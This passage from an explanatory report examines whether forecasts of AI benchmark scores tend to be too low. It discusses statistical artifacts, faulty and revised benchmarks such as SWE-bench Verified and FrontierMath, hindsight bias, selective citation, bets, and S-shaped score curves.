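The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. The standard error usually depends on the number of test questions, n, but the researchers used √n in place of n so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers counted as high.

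That result depends heavily on the square root. Here is the index for an invented benchmark of 500 questions:

| Best and fifth-best scores | Questions used in the formula | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 22 (√500) | 0.77 | High |
| 40% and 35% | 22 (√500) | 0.89 | High |
| 90% and 85% | 500 | 0.003 | Very low |

When the researchers switched to the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The table also shows that a benchmark can count as saturated even when the best model fails most of the questions, because the index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't mean the task is solved. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore doesn't mean AI systems have mastered half of the benchmarks.

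Saturation was only modestly more common among older benchmarks. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. The requirement for recent scores also excluded old benchmarks that researchers had abandoned.

The study includes no forecasts, so it can't show whether anyone expected too little progress. But it does suggest that the existing forecasting record may not apply to all benchmarks. Forecasting questions tend to be about prominent benchmarks, on which companies are trying to raise their scores. If scores rise unusually fast on those, forecasters may really underpredict progress there but not on the thousands of other benchmarks.

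### Milestones scored too early

When people forecast dates, the early arrivals can be scored first. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster considers twenty milestones and thinks each is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. The median date for each is the end of 2029. If the forecaster is exactly right about the chances, about two will arrive each year:

| At the end of | Arrived before the median date | Arrived after it | Still open |
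|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 2028 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 2031 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2034 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who scores the arrivals at the end of 2028 is certain to find that all eight came early, because the median forecast date was in 2029. An unbiased forecaster would see this only once in 256 tries if the eight were a fair sample of independent milestones, but the sample excludes any milestone that came late.

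The solution is to count the open milestones too. The forecaster gave each of the twenty a 40% chance of being reached by the end of 2028, which implies that eight would be reached, and eight were. When Dillon counted open questions this way, an apparent lean towards underprediction on Metaculus disappeared. The Olympiad question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could also be scored before its deadline only if AI succeeded.

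Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem, since "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes in 2026 but can't resolve as no until the deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. When only the questions that had already resolved were scored, the forecasts looked too low at every date before the last deadline. Once all the deadlines had passed, they looked almost perfectly calibrated.

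Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. As of August 2024, 35 of them had resolved with their deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 questions (1.7% of the total) made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts.

This kind of shift can't be much larger than the share of questions scored early, so it is small for Metaculus as a whole. It could be much larger in small collections of AI questions with distant deadlines. If a fifth of the questions in a set had resolved ahead of a future deadline, the shift could approach 20 percentage points.

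Lehmann recommends excluding every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is known. Metaculus already corrects for this bias in its public track record. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) also excluded 35 such events, and warns that grouping questions by how long they actually took to resolve brings the bias back.

Early resolution may also have the opposite effect, by leading forecasters to overpredict progress. Lehmann points out that those who want good scores soon have a reason to exaggerate the chance of early events, because a forecast that something will happen late can't be rewarded until later.

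Early scoring clearly creates a false appearance of bias, but it can't explain the errors in Hypermind's contest or the AI Digest survey for 2025. Forecasters in both predicted the best score on a fixed date, and those dates had passed when the forecasts were scored.

### Records set by the best of many systems

A question about the state-of-the-art score resolves on a maximum, which will usually be higher than a typical system's score. Suppose ten companies each plan to release a system, and a forecaster expects each to score 60, with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected best score is:

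60 + 1.54 × 5 = 67.7

The number 1.54 is how far above the average, in standard deviations, the highest of ten draws will be on average. It rises with the number of systems, while correlation between their scores reduces the effect:

| Number of systems | Expected best score, independent | Expected best score, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
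| 10 | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| 50 | 71.2 | 68.0 |

If scores are independent, increasing the number of systems from ten to fifty raises the expected top score by 3.5 points, even though the average system is no better. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how many systems will compete and how good they will be.

Some of the variation between systems is luck, especially on small tests like the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19%, plus or minus 6 points, on the 48 private problems of the hardest tier. On the 290 private problems of the easier tiers, the margin is 3 points.

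A forecaster who is asked to predict the record score, but gives the distribution for a single system, centred on 60, will on average see a result near the 94th percentile of that forecast. The forecaster has underpredicted the record, but will wrongly appear to have underestimated the AI systems, each of which scored 60 on average, as expected. A forecaster who allows for the number of systems will show no bias.

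AI Digest's respondents were about 6.6 points too low on average on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Forecasting a typical system's score instead of the highest might cause an error of about that size, but there is no evidence that they did this. The 37.6-point miss on MATH in 2022 was far too large to explain this way, because the scores of ten independent systems would need a standard deviation of about 24 points.

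### One advance that moves many benchmarks

The same advance can raise scores on very different tests. Ott and colleagues note that researchers adapted image-recognition methods to classify text, and later adapted the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to images. Such shared surprises make forecasts correlated, and ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 can provide less information than two independent ones.

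Suppose n forecast errors have the same variance, σ², and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent questions:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | Twenty questions count as | A hundred questions count as |
|---|---|---|
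| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand questions would count as fewer than two.

Lopsided records are much more common when forecast errors share causes. If an unbiased forecaster answered 20 independent questions, 15 or more results would be above the median forecast only about once in 48 tries. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the number of results above the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, so it would be 15 or more two times in seven. It would be five or fewer just as often. Shared causes therefore make a lopsided record weaker evidence of bias, but they don't make misses in one direction more likely than in the other.

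Questions provide much more evidence when they are spread over time. Suppose the twenty questions cover five years, with four in each, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a year but none between years. The twenty then count as eight independent questions, compared with fewer than two if they all fell in the same year.

Nobody has measured well how correlated AI forecasting errors are across benchmarks, and 0.5 may be too high for some years. In 2025, AI Digest's respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points but overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7, so their errors didn't all go in the same direction. The 2022 misses on MATH and MMLU look much more like a single surprise.

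Measurements can also share a source of error. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public evidence of AI progress up to 12 August 2026, using 62 selected AI systems. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon research. Costa calculated that the sources were as concentrated as 1.85 sources of equal size would be. If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, that affects all 52 measurements. The audit is a single-author preprint and its sample is not representative, so METR's share may be very different elsewhere.

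### SWE-bench Verified and faulty tests

A forecast can also go wrong because the test is faulty, or because it changes before the result comes in. The direction of the error depends on what happened:

| Problem with the measure | Effect on scores | How fair forecasts of ability will look |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked wrong | Lower | Too high |
| Such mistakes corrected after the forecast | Higher | Too low |
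| Test problems present in training data | Higher | Too low |
| Better test software or looser limits | Higher | Too low |

SWE-bench Verified had both faults that work in opposite directions. It has 500 problems, and AI systems can't see the tests that grade their repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

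They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one solution. In one case, the tests looked for a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair using another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. That is below both the 85% that *AI 2027* forecast for August 2025 and the 88% that AI Digest's respondents forecast for December. Some of the apparent overprediction of AI agents may therefore have come from trusting the test too much. That can't explain all of it, since the actual scores, 74.5% and 80.9%, were also below 84%.

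Forecasters had some reason to expect a ceiling below 100%, but perhaps not one this low. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Training data, by contrast, probably raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one problem, the model used knowledge of a later version of the software to help guess a requirement missing from the description. If all 31 successes depended on such knowledge, they added about 6 points to its score. Nobody knows whether, across the whole record, this raised scores more than the faulty tests lowered them.

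Changes in test software can also raise scores without any new model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that runs SWE-bench Verified, along with the limits on how much text a model may process, and scores rose significantly when it retested key models. A forecast made from the old scores but settled on the new ones would be more likely to look too low. Developers have also left out different problems from the benchmark's 500. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of them, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

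### FrontierMath and corrected editions

FrontierMath changed even more in November 2025, when Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem because the models kept reaching the old limit. AI Digest's respondents had made their forecasts at least ten months earlier. Under the old limit, the year-end record of 40.7% might have been lower, and their median forecast of 40% might have been slightly too high instead of almost exactly right.

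Larger changes followed in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%:

| Number of problems | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original edition | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
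| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| New edition | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new edition but all scored higher. Checking an old forecast against a new score was therefore unreliable, though comparisons between models were still fairly safe.

This affects one of the best-known recent examples of underprediction. When Todd forecast 32% in August 2025, only the original edition existed. If the 94% that he compares with it is a score on the new edition of Tiers 1–3, part of his 62-point miss comes from the corrections. In the extreme case, a system that solved 94% of the 172 unchanged problems would have received no credit for any of the others in their original form. It would then have scored 54% on the original edition, 22 points above Todd's forecast. His miss on that edition would probably have been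 between 22 and 62 points, since not every error would have made a model lose the point. The corrections could therefore have exaggerated Todd's miss a great deal, but they can't account for all of it.

Revisions can distort trends as well as single scores. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its original time-horizon tasks and a revised set. Each doubling on the old measure corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If a forecaster correctly expected eightfold growth on the old measure, time horizons would grow about twelvefold on the new one, and the forecast would look too low. The twelvefold figure is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and the true figure could be anywhere from about eightfold to eighteenfold.

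Changing how a benchmark is measured can make forecasts look biased when they aren't, and several common changes make fair forecasts look too low. Question writers can limit the problem by naming the edition, the test software and the limits in advance. If the edition changes anyway, converting the scores requires testing the same systems on both editions. Costa estimates that detecting even a 10% difference in how fast the two editions' scores rise would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both, several times as many as were available for METR's tasks.

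## Which forecasting errors get remembered and cited?

Most people never see the whole record of AI forecasts, so their impression of it depends on which errors writers repeat and on memory, which hindsight bias distorts. This bias doesn't necessarily favour the claim that forecasters underestimate AI, and it may even hide some underestimates.

### The hindsight experiments

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments that opened up research on hindsight. In the first, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group of students estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one outcome, different for each group, as the real one. The sentence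 was therefore false for three of the four groups.

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, students who thought an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who didn't know the result. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled, rising most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. If hindsight doubled an AI forecaster's odds in the same way, a result originally given a 5% chance would later seem to have had a chance of nearly 10%.

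In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who hadn't been told it. The third experiment showed that people also overestimate how much others knew before the event.

People's memories of their own predictions change too. *Hindsight Bias*, by Blank, Musch and Pohl, describes a study in which people misremembered their predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. People tend to remember their predictions as closer to the outcome than they were, according to *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021).

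Some of this change can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After drawing two red and two blue balls, the next seems equally likely to be either colour. If it is blue, that is a reason to think the urn held more blue balls than red all along. Similarly, a high score on MATH is evidence that the problems were easier for AI than they had looked. But Fischhoff and Beyth were convinced that in real life people often learn nothing and only make the event feel less surprising.

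Hindsight bias is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgments are normally distributed, a typical person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, an effect of about the same size. Both reviews found particularly large effects for general-knowledge questions, so real events such as AI results may produce smaller ones.

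FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work, with mixed results. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. In one of these, a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 across all their comparisons combined. The two failures may not be independent, because both also studied symptoms of depression and reported their main result in almost the same words. Far more evidence than these three attempts supports hindsight bias, but the size of the effect clearly varies a lot between studies.

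### Why hindsight can hide underprediction

Hindsight can make forecasting errors look smaller, whether the forecast was too low or too high. A researcher who expected a score of 13% on MATH in June 2022 might now remember expecting 25%. The result was 50.3%, so the researcher would remember a miss of about 25 points instead of about 37. Someone who expected driverless cars everywhere by 2020 may likewise remember having had doubts. If most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, people relying on memory would notice less underprediction than there was.

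Forecasters who forget being surprised would learn less from their errors, because they would have no reason to give wider ranges next time. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who don't notice how often events have surprised them may be surprised even more in future.

Hindsight can still damage forecasters' reputations. Because people overestimate what others could have known, a miss that was hard to avoid may look careless. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence points out that everyone who evaluates an intelligence analyst's work, including the analyst, does so in hindsight. Warnings don't seem to help. Guilbault and colleagues found as much hindsight bias in experiments designed to reduce it as in other experiments. A written forecast preserves the number that was predicted, but a later reader may still think the right number was obvious.

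### How selective citation could create the impression

Selective memory affects which forecasts people recall, not how they remember each one. A score that jumps from 7% to 50% makes a better story than one that ends the year 10 points below a forecast. The same person could forget having been surprised by a result and still tell others how wrong the experts were about it.

Suppose forecasters make forty calibrated forecasts. On average, four results will be above their forecasts' 90th percentile and four below the 10th. If writers cite each large underprediction five times and each large overprediction once, underpredictions will receive 20 of the 24 citations, or 83%, even though the forecasters had no bias.

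More generally, suppose a record contains U large underpredictions and O large overpredictions, and writers cite each underprediction k times as often:

share of citations that are underpredictions = kU ÷ (kU + O)

| Large misses in the full record | Cited equally often | Underpredictions cited twice as often | Underpredictions cited five times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 too low, 4 too high | 50% | 67% | 83% |
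| 6 too low, 2 too high | 75% | 86% | 94% |
| 2 too low, 6 too high | 25% | 40% | 63% |

In the last row, forecasters expected too much progress three times as often as too little, but a reader would get the opposite impression. We therefore can't infer the direction of the bias from the share of citations unless we also know k. An 83% share could come from selective citation of a balanced record, or from fair citation of a record with five underpredictions for every overprediction.

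Forecasting errors can be remembered selectively even when writers are honest. Someone warning that AI may catch governments unprepared will naturally mention the times when it advanced faster than forecast. Later writers then copy these examples, and one miss can end up in dozens of articles.

### What two accounts of the evidence leave out

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, is a good example of such copying. It says that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and that researchers persistently underestimate how soon breakthroughs will come. It cites a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra, which Kelsey Piper helped to draft, for several of its examples.

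Both accounts draw on Steinhardt's work and on the AI Impacts surveys, but they select different results:

| Result | Planned Obsolescence | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU, far too low | Included | Included |
| 2022 forecast for video recognition, slightly too low | Left out | Left out |
| 2022 forecast for CIFAR-10 robustness, slightly too high | Left out | Left out |
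| Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts, one slightly too high and one slightly too low | Included, as an improvement | Included, as further underestimates |
| 2016 survey, with games and robotics slower than expected | Included | Left out |
| 2022 survey, with two milestones reached much earlier than expected | Included | Included |

Cotra had some reason to leave out the two vision benchmarks, since her post asks whether progress in language models surprised people. Grey and Segerie leave them out too, which matters more because their claim is about AI in general. They also describe the 2021 contest as covering two benchmarks, when it covered four.

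Grey and Segerie's account of the next year is harder to defend. They write that forecasters "again underestimated progress" and then report that the results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. But Steinhardt and Metaculus had both expected slightly too much on MATH, and only Hypermind's forecasters had expected too little. All three were too low on MMLU, and Grey and Segerie include a chart of an MMLU forecast that was far too low. A fair summary would be that forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, one group of them badly, and had mixed results on MATH.

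Grey and Segerie then add, as though it were a finding, that experts had underpredicted progress even more than forecasters. Steinhardt had believed this in 2022, based on informal hallway conversations, but no longer believed it when he wrote the post they cite. By August 2023, he had seen the experts' written forecasts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and judged them better than the superforecasters', which he described as the reverse of his earlier impression.

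Steinhardt thought the experts in the tournament might have been unusually good, since people who choose to register forecasts may be more likely to get them right. He also guessed that effort mattered. The tournament required numerical forecasts and offered a little money for accuracy, whereas people can make casual remarks without much thought. He concluded that experts' formal predictions deserve more trust than their casual ones. The same caution applies to anecdotes about researchers' surprise. Cotra, then a grantmaker, reports that many academics told her privately that GPT-4 had surprised them, but their accounts can't be used to calculate an outcome percentile.

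Grey and Segerie also describe progress on ARC-AGI as a jump from 5% to 87.5% in 2024. The 5% was the score of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, but specialised systems in a public contest had reached 55.5% that year. The best score therefore rose much less than they describe. They say that years of slow progress had led many to expect it to stay slow, but they give no dated forecast.

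All the examples in their section on AI's unpredictability are of progress that was faster than expected, although forecasts that were too high would have illustrated the point just as well. They wrote in September 2025, though, so they couldn't have known how far scores on Humanity's Last Exam would fall short of the forecasts for that year.

Other prominent statements vary in whether they mention exceptions to the underestimates. The Vox headline about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "They were all wrong," doesn't account for the experts who gave the QuALITY result almost an even chance. Todd's title says that "almost everyone" underestimated recent progress, but he reports that the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the underestimates of AI alongside the overestimates of climate technology.

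### Bets that went badly for sceptics

Lost bets make memorable examples because someone has to admit being wrong. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by 2026:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- A company trains a single model with an extremely large amount of computing power, or with hardware worth $1 billion.
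- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu in December. Barnett thought he hadn't lost yet but almost certainly would, and that any win would probably be on a technicality. He was right to concede, because AI had passed 90% on MATH by January 2025 and won Olympiad gold that July, which was enough to decide the bet.

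The bet is weaker evidence of underprediction than it seems. They also offered a version for 2030 in which they would win $3,000 or lose $1,000. At those odds, the bet made sense for anyone who thought the chance of winning was above 25%, so a person could have offered it while expecting two or more of the seven things to happen. Barnett said he had never been very confident of winning.

His explanation of the loss also suggests that the benchmarks were chosen carelessly. After Minerva's result, he downloaded MATH and found many simple exercises where he had expected difficult competition problems. He later estimated that about 80% of the problems needed little mathematical insight. He came to think that six of the seven predictions had been poor, but still suspected that he and Besiroglu had been right about the dishwashing robot. People who cite the bet simply as a sceptic's defeat leave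 out that exception.

Barnett was surprised afterwards that so few people had taken the bet, because he thought anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how weak the predictions were. That may be partly hindsight, since one reader who worked with robots predicted when the offer appeared that AI would not reach 90% on MATH or win Olympiad gold even by 2030. Several readers also objected that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe had little reason to take the bet, because they would have little use for money that arrived just before it.

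By January 2023, Barnett was betting on fast progress. ChatGPT had got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's labour economics midterm, and in *AI Bet!* Caplan bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by 30 January 2029. Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, well above the 60 needed for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He also wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam. To check, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, and it got the highest score in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

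Caplan had put his expectations in writing, and they were clearly too low. But the miss became famous partly because he so rarely loses bets, as the Guardian headline *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) suggests. If his 95% figure were right and he bet against twenty heavily promoted technologies, he would expect to win about nineteen times, and the one loss would be the most interesting to write about.

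Bets, like other questions with a deadline, tend to produce bad news for sceptics first. Caplan could see within months that he would probably lose to Barnett, but he can't win that bet before 2029. He has another bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who will owe him money if AI hasn't brought about doomsday by 1 January 2030. Nobody can count Yudkowsky's bet as a failed prediction of fast progress until then.

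### Sceptics choose their examples too

People who think AI is overhyped like to cite a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. A decade later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

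Hinton's prediction was plainly wrong as career advice, but it is harder to score as a forecast of what AI could do. He named no test for whether a system was better than a radiologist, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. His prediction and the car companies' promises about self-driving are good evidence that prominent people have expected too much of AI. But because they concern professions and products, they are little evidence of whether forecasts of benchmark scores tend to be too low. Similarly, a lost bet about exams is little evidence of when AI will replace economists.

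Caplan's 95% has a similar weakness. He doesn't list the technologies behind it, so the figure may depend on which disappointments he remembered. One reader of his post also pointed out that always predicting failure would be right most of the time but would miss every technology that changed the world.

Other sceptics choose tasks that AI is bad at. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argues that AGI is not close because the best models still fail at things people find easy. It cites that score and o4-mini's inability to play hangman. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Even before that, the 3% did not show that anyone had overpredicted progress, because the post doesn't compare it with a forecast.

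Concentrating on failures can be reasonable when the question is whether a system matches people in general. A computer that plays chess badly clearly lacks human-level general intelligence, but so may one that plays superbly, so failures at simple tasks can reveal more than successes at hard ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts, because a score above the median forecast and a score equally far below it are both errors.

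Someone who expects AGI to take decades can still forecast rapid benchmark progress because, as Epoch AI points out, they may think that scores reveal little about progress towards human-level AI. Barnett, for example, saw a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Over about two years, he moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from around 2030 to 2025. He moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047, which was still decades away.

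### Has anyone counted the citations?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often people cite AI forecasts that were too low compared with those that were too high. The five-to-one ratio in the example above is invented, and the true ratio could be anywhere from one-to-one to much higher than five-to-one. The errors in Grey and Segerie's chapter show that selective citation happens, but two accounts, one of which borrows from the other, can't show how common it is.

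To count which errors get cited, researchers could start with a fixed list of forecasts, such as every question in Hypermind's contest, the Metaculus tournament and the AI Digest survey, and search a broad sample of articles, papers and talks for mentions of each one. They would have to compare misses of similar size, because people have good reason to cite a 38-point error more often than a 4-point one. The forecasts for MATH in 2022 and for Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 would be interesting to compare, although the MATH forecasts have had three more years to be cited.

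## Why would forecasters underpredict benchmark scores?

Selective citation can exaggerate how often forecasters underpredict scores, but the 2022 forecast for MATH was 37.6 points too low. Possible causes include the shape of benchmark score curves, poor intuition for fast growth and a real acceleration in AI. Each would produce a different pattern of errors, so we can test them by checking who erred, when and on which benchmarks.

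### Scores follow an S-shaped curve

A benchmark score can't pass 100%, so it can't keep rising at the same rate forever. Scores usually rise slowly at first, fastest near the middle and slowly again near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a curve of this shape to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

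C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how varied the problems are. If they are all about equally hard, α is high, and a model that starts to solve some of them will soon solve most.

Suppose α(C − D) rises by 1 in every period. Statisticians call this unit a logit, and each logit multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 2.7. Ability grows steadily, but the score doesn't. Here is what happens to a forecaster who expects each gain to repeat the last one:

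| Last two scores | Straight-line forecast | Next score | Next score minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7%, 11.9% | 19.1% | 26.9% | +7.8 |
| 11.9%, 26.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | +8.1 |
| 26.9%, 50.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 |
| 50.0%, 73.1% | 96.2% | 88.1% | −8.1 |
| 73.1%, 88.1% | 103.1% | 95.3% | −7.8 |

The forecaster's predictions are too low while the benchmark is hard and too high once AI has solved most of it. These errors cancel out over the whole curve, but not if most forecasting questions are about new benchmarks. Question writers have good reason to prefer new benchmarks because a nearly saturated one leaves little to forecast.

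The error is much larger for longer forecasts. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 4.7% to 11.9% and extends that trend in a straight line for three more periods will predict 33.5%, but the score will be 73.1%. That miss is slightly larger than the one on MATH, even though ability grew no faster than before.

Many of the errors in earlier forecasts fit this pattern. Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MATH when the score stood at 6.9%. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were slightly too high a year later, when it stood at 50.3%. AI Digest's respondents were too low on OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the best reported score was already 71.7%. Forecasters were also too low on MMLU, which started at almost 50% but was still in the lower half of its curve. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing earns 25%,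 and the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score is 62.5%.

Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, because forecasters overpredicted its scores even though the best score at release was 9.1%. Early scores are little help in predicting when rapid improvement will begin. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A forecaster who fits an S-curve at that stage may therefore still underpredict later scores.

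Percentages can also make errors of the same size look different. AI Digest's respondents forecast 12.6 points too low on OSWorld and 7.1 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. In logits, the errors were 0.57 and 0.55, because gaining a point near the top of the scale takes more ability than gaining one near the middle. The logit errors on OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath average almost exactly zero, so the survey's overall underprediction in logits comes almost entirely from Cybench, where the forecast was about one logit too low. This comparison holds only if scores rise equally steeply with ability on each benchmark and a perfect score is possible on each, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified.

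### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a series that grew about 2.7-fold every year and asked them to predict its value in the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, and nine in ten people gave less than half of that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that when the true series is e^(bx), where x is the number of periods, a typical person continues it as roughly e^(βbx), with β usually below 0.2. People realise that the quantity multiplies, but use far too small a multiplier. Someone with a β of 0.2 would treat a quantity that doubles every four months as though it doubled every 20 months.

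Later experiments found the same error in other settings. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people grossly underestimated growth in both tables and graphs, but did much better with falling series. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that people also misjudged growth that had already happened. In March 2020, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

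Education doesn't remove the bias. The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew about the bias, but still showed it. How the data are plotted seems to matter more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people, predictions were much closer to the target when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line.

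Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so it isn't clear that any of this applies to them. Near the bottom of an S-curve, growth is close to exponential, so someone who underestimates exponential growth will forecast too low. But removing the bias could cause the opposite error. A forecaster who assumes that each score in the example will grow by the same factor as the previous one will forecast 30.0%, 60.7% and 93.0%, while the actual scores are 26.9%, 50.0% and 73.1%. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) makes a similar point about real-world growth, which usually meets a limit in the long run.

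The research applies better to measures without a fixed ceiling, such as METR's time horizon. For 2026, forecasts by experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, although it had recently been doubling every 4.2 months. That gives a β of about 0.6, so if the recent trend continues, their forecasts will have been much closer than those in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments.

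Forecasts of two other quantities without a ceiling fit this explanation less well. AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue even though many of them correctly expected it to multiply. Metaculus users overestimated computing power, another quantity that tends to grow exponentially.

### Expecting growth to slow down

People also tend to assume that a steep rise will level off. Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested three explanations for this in *Trend Damping*. In their first experiment, several hundred online participants looked at graphs of a company's last 50 sales figures and predicted the next eight. The graphs differed in how sharply sales sped up or slowed down.

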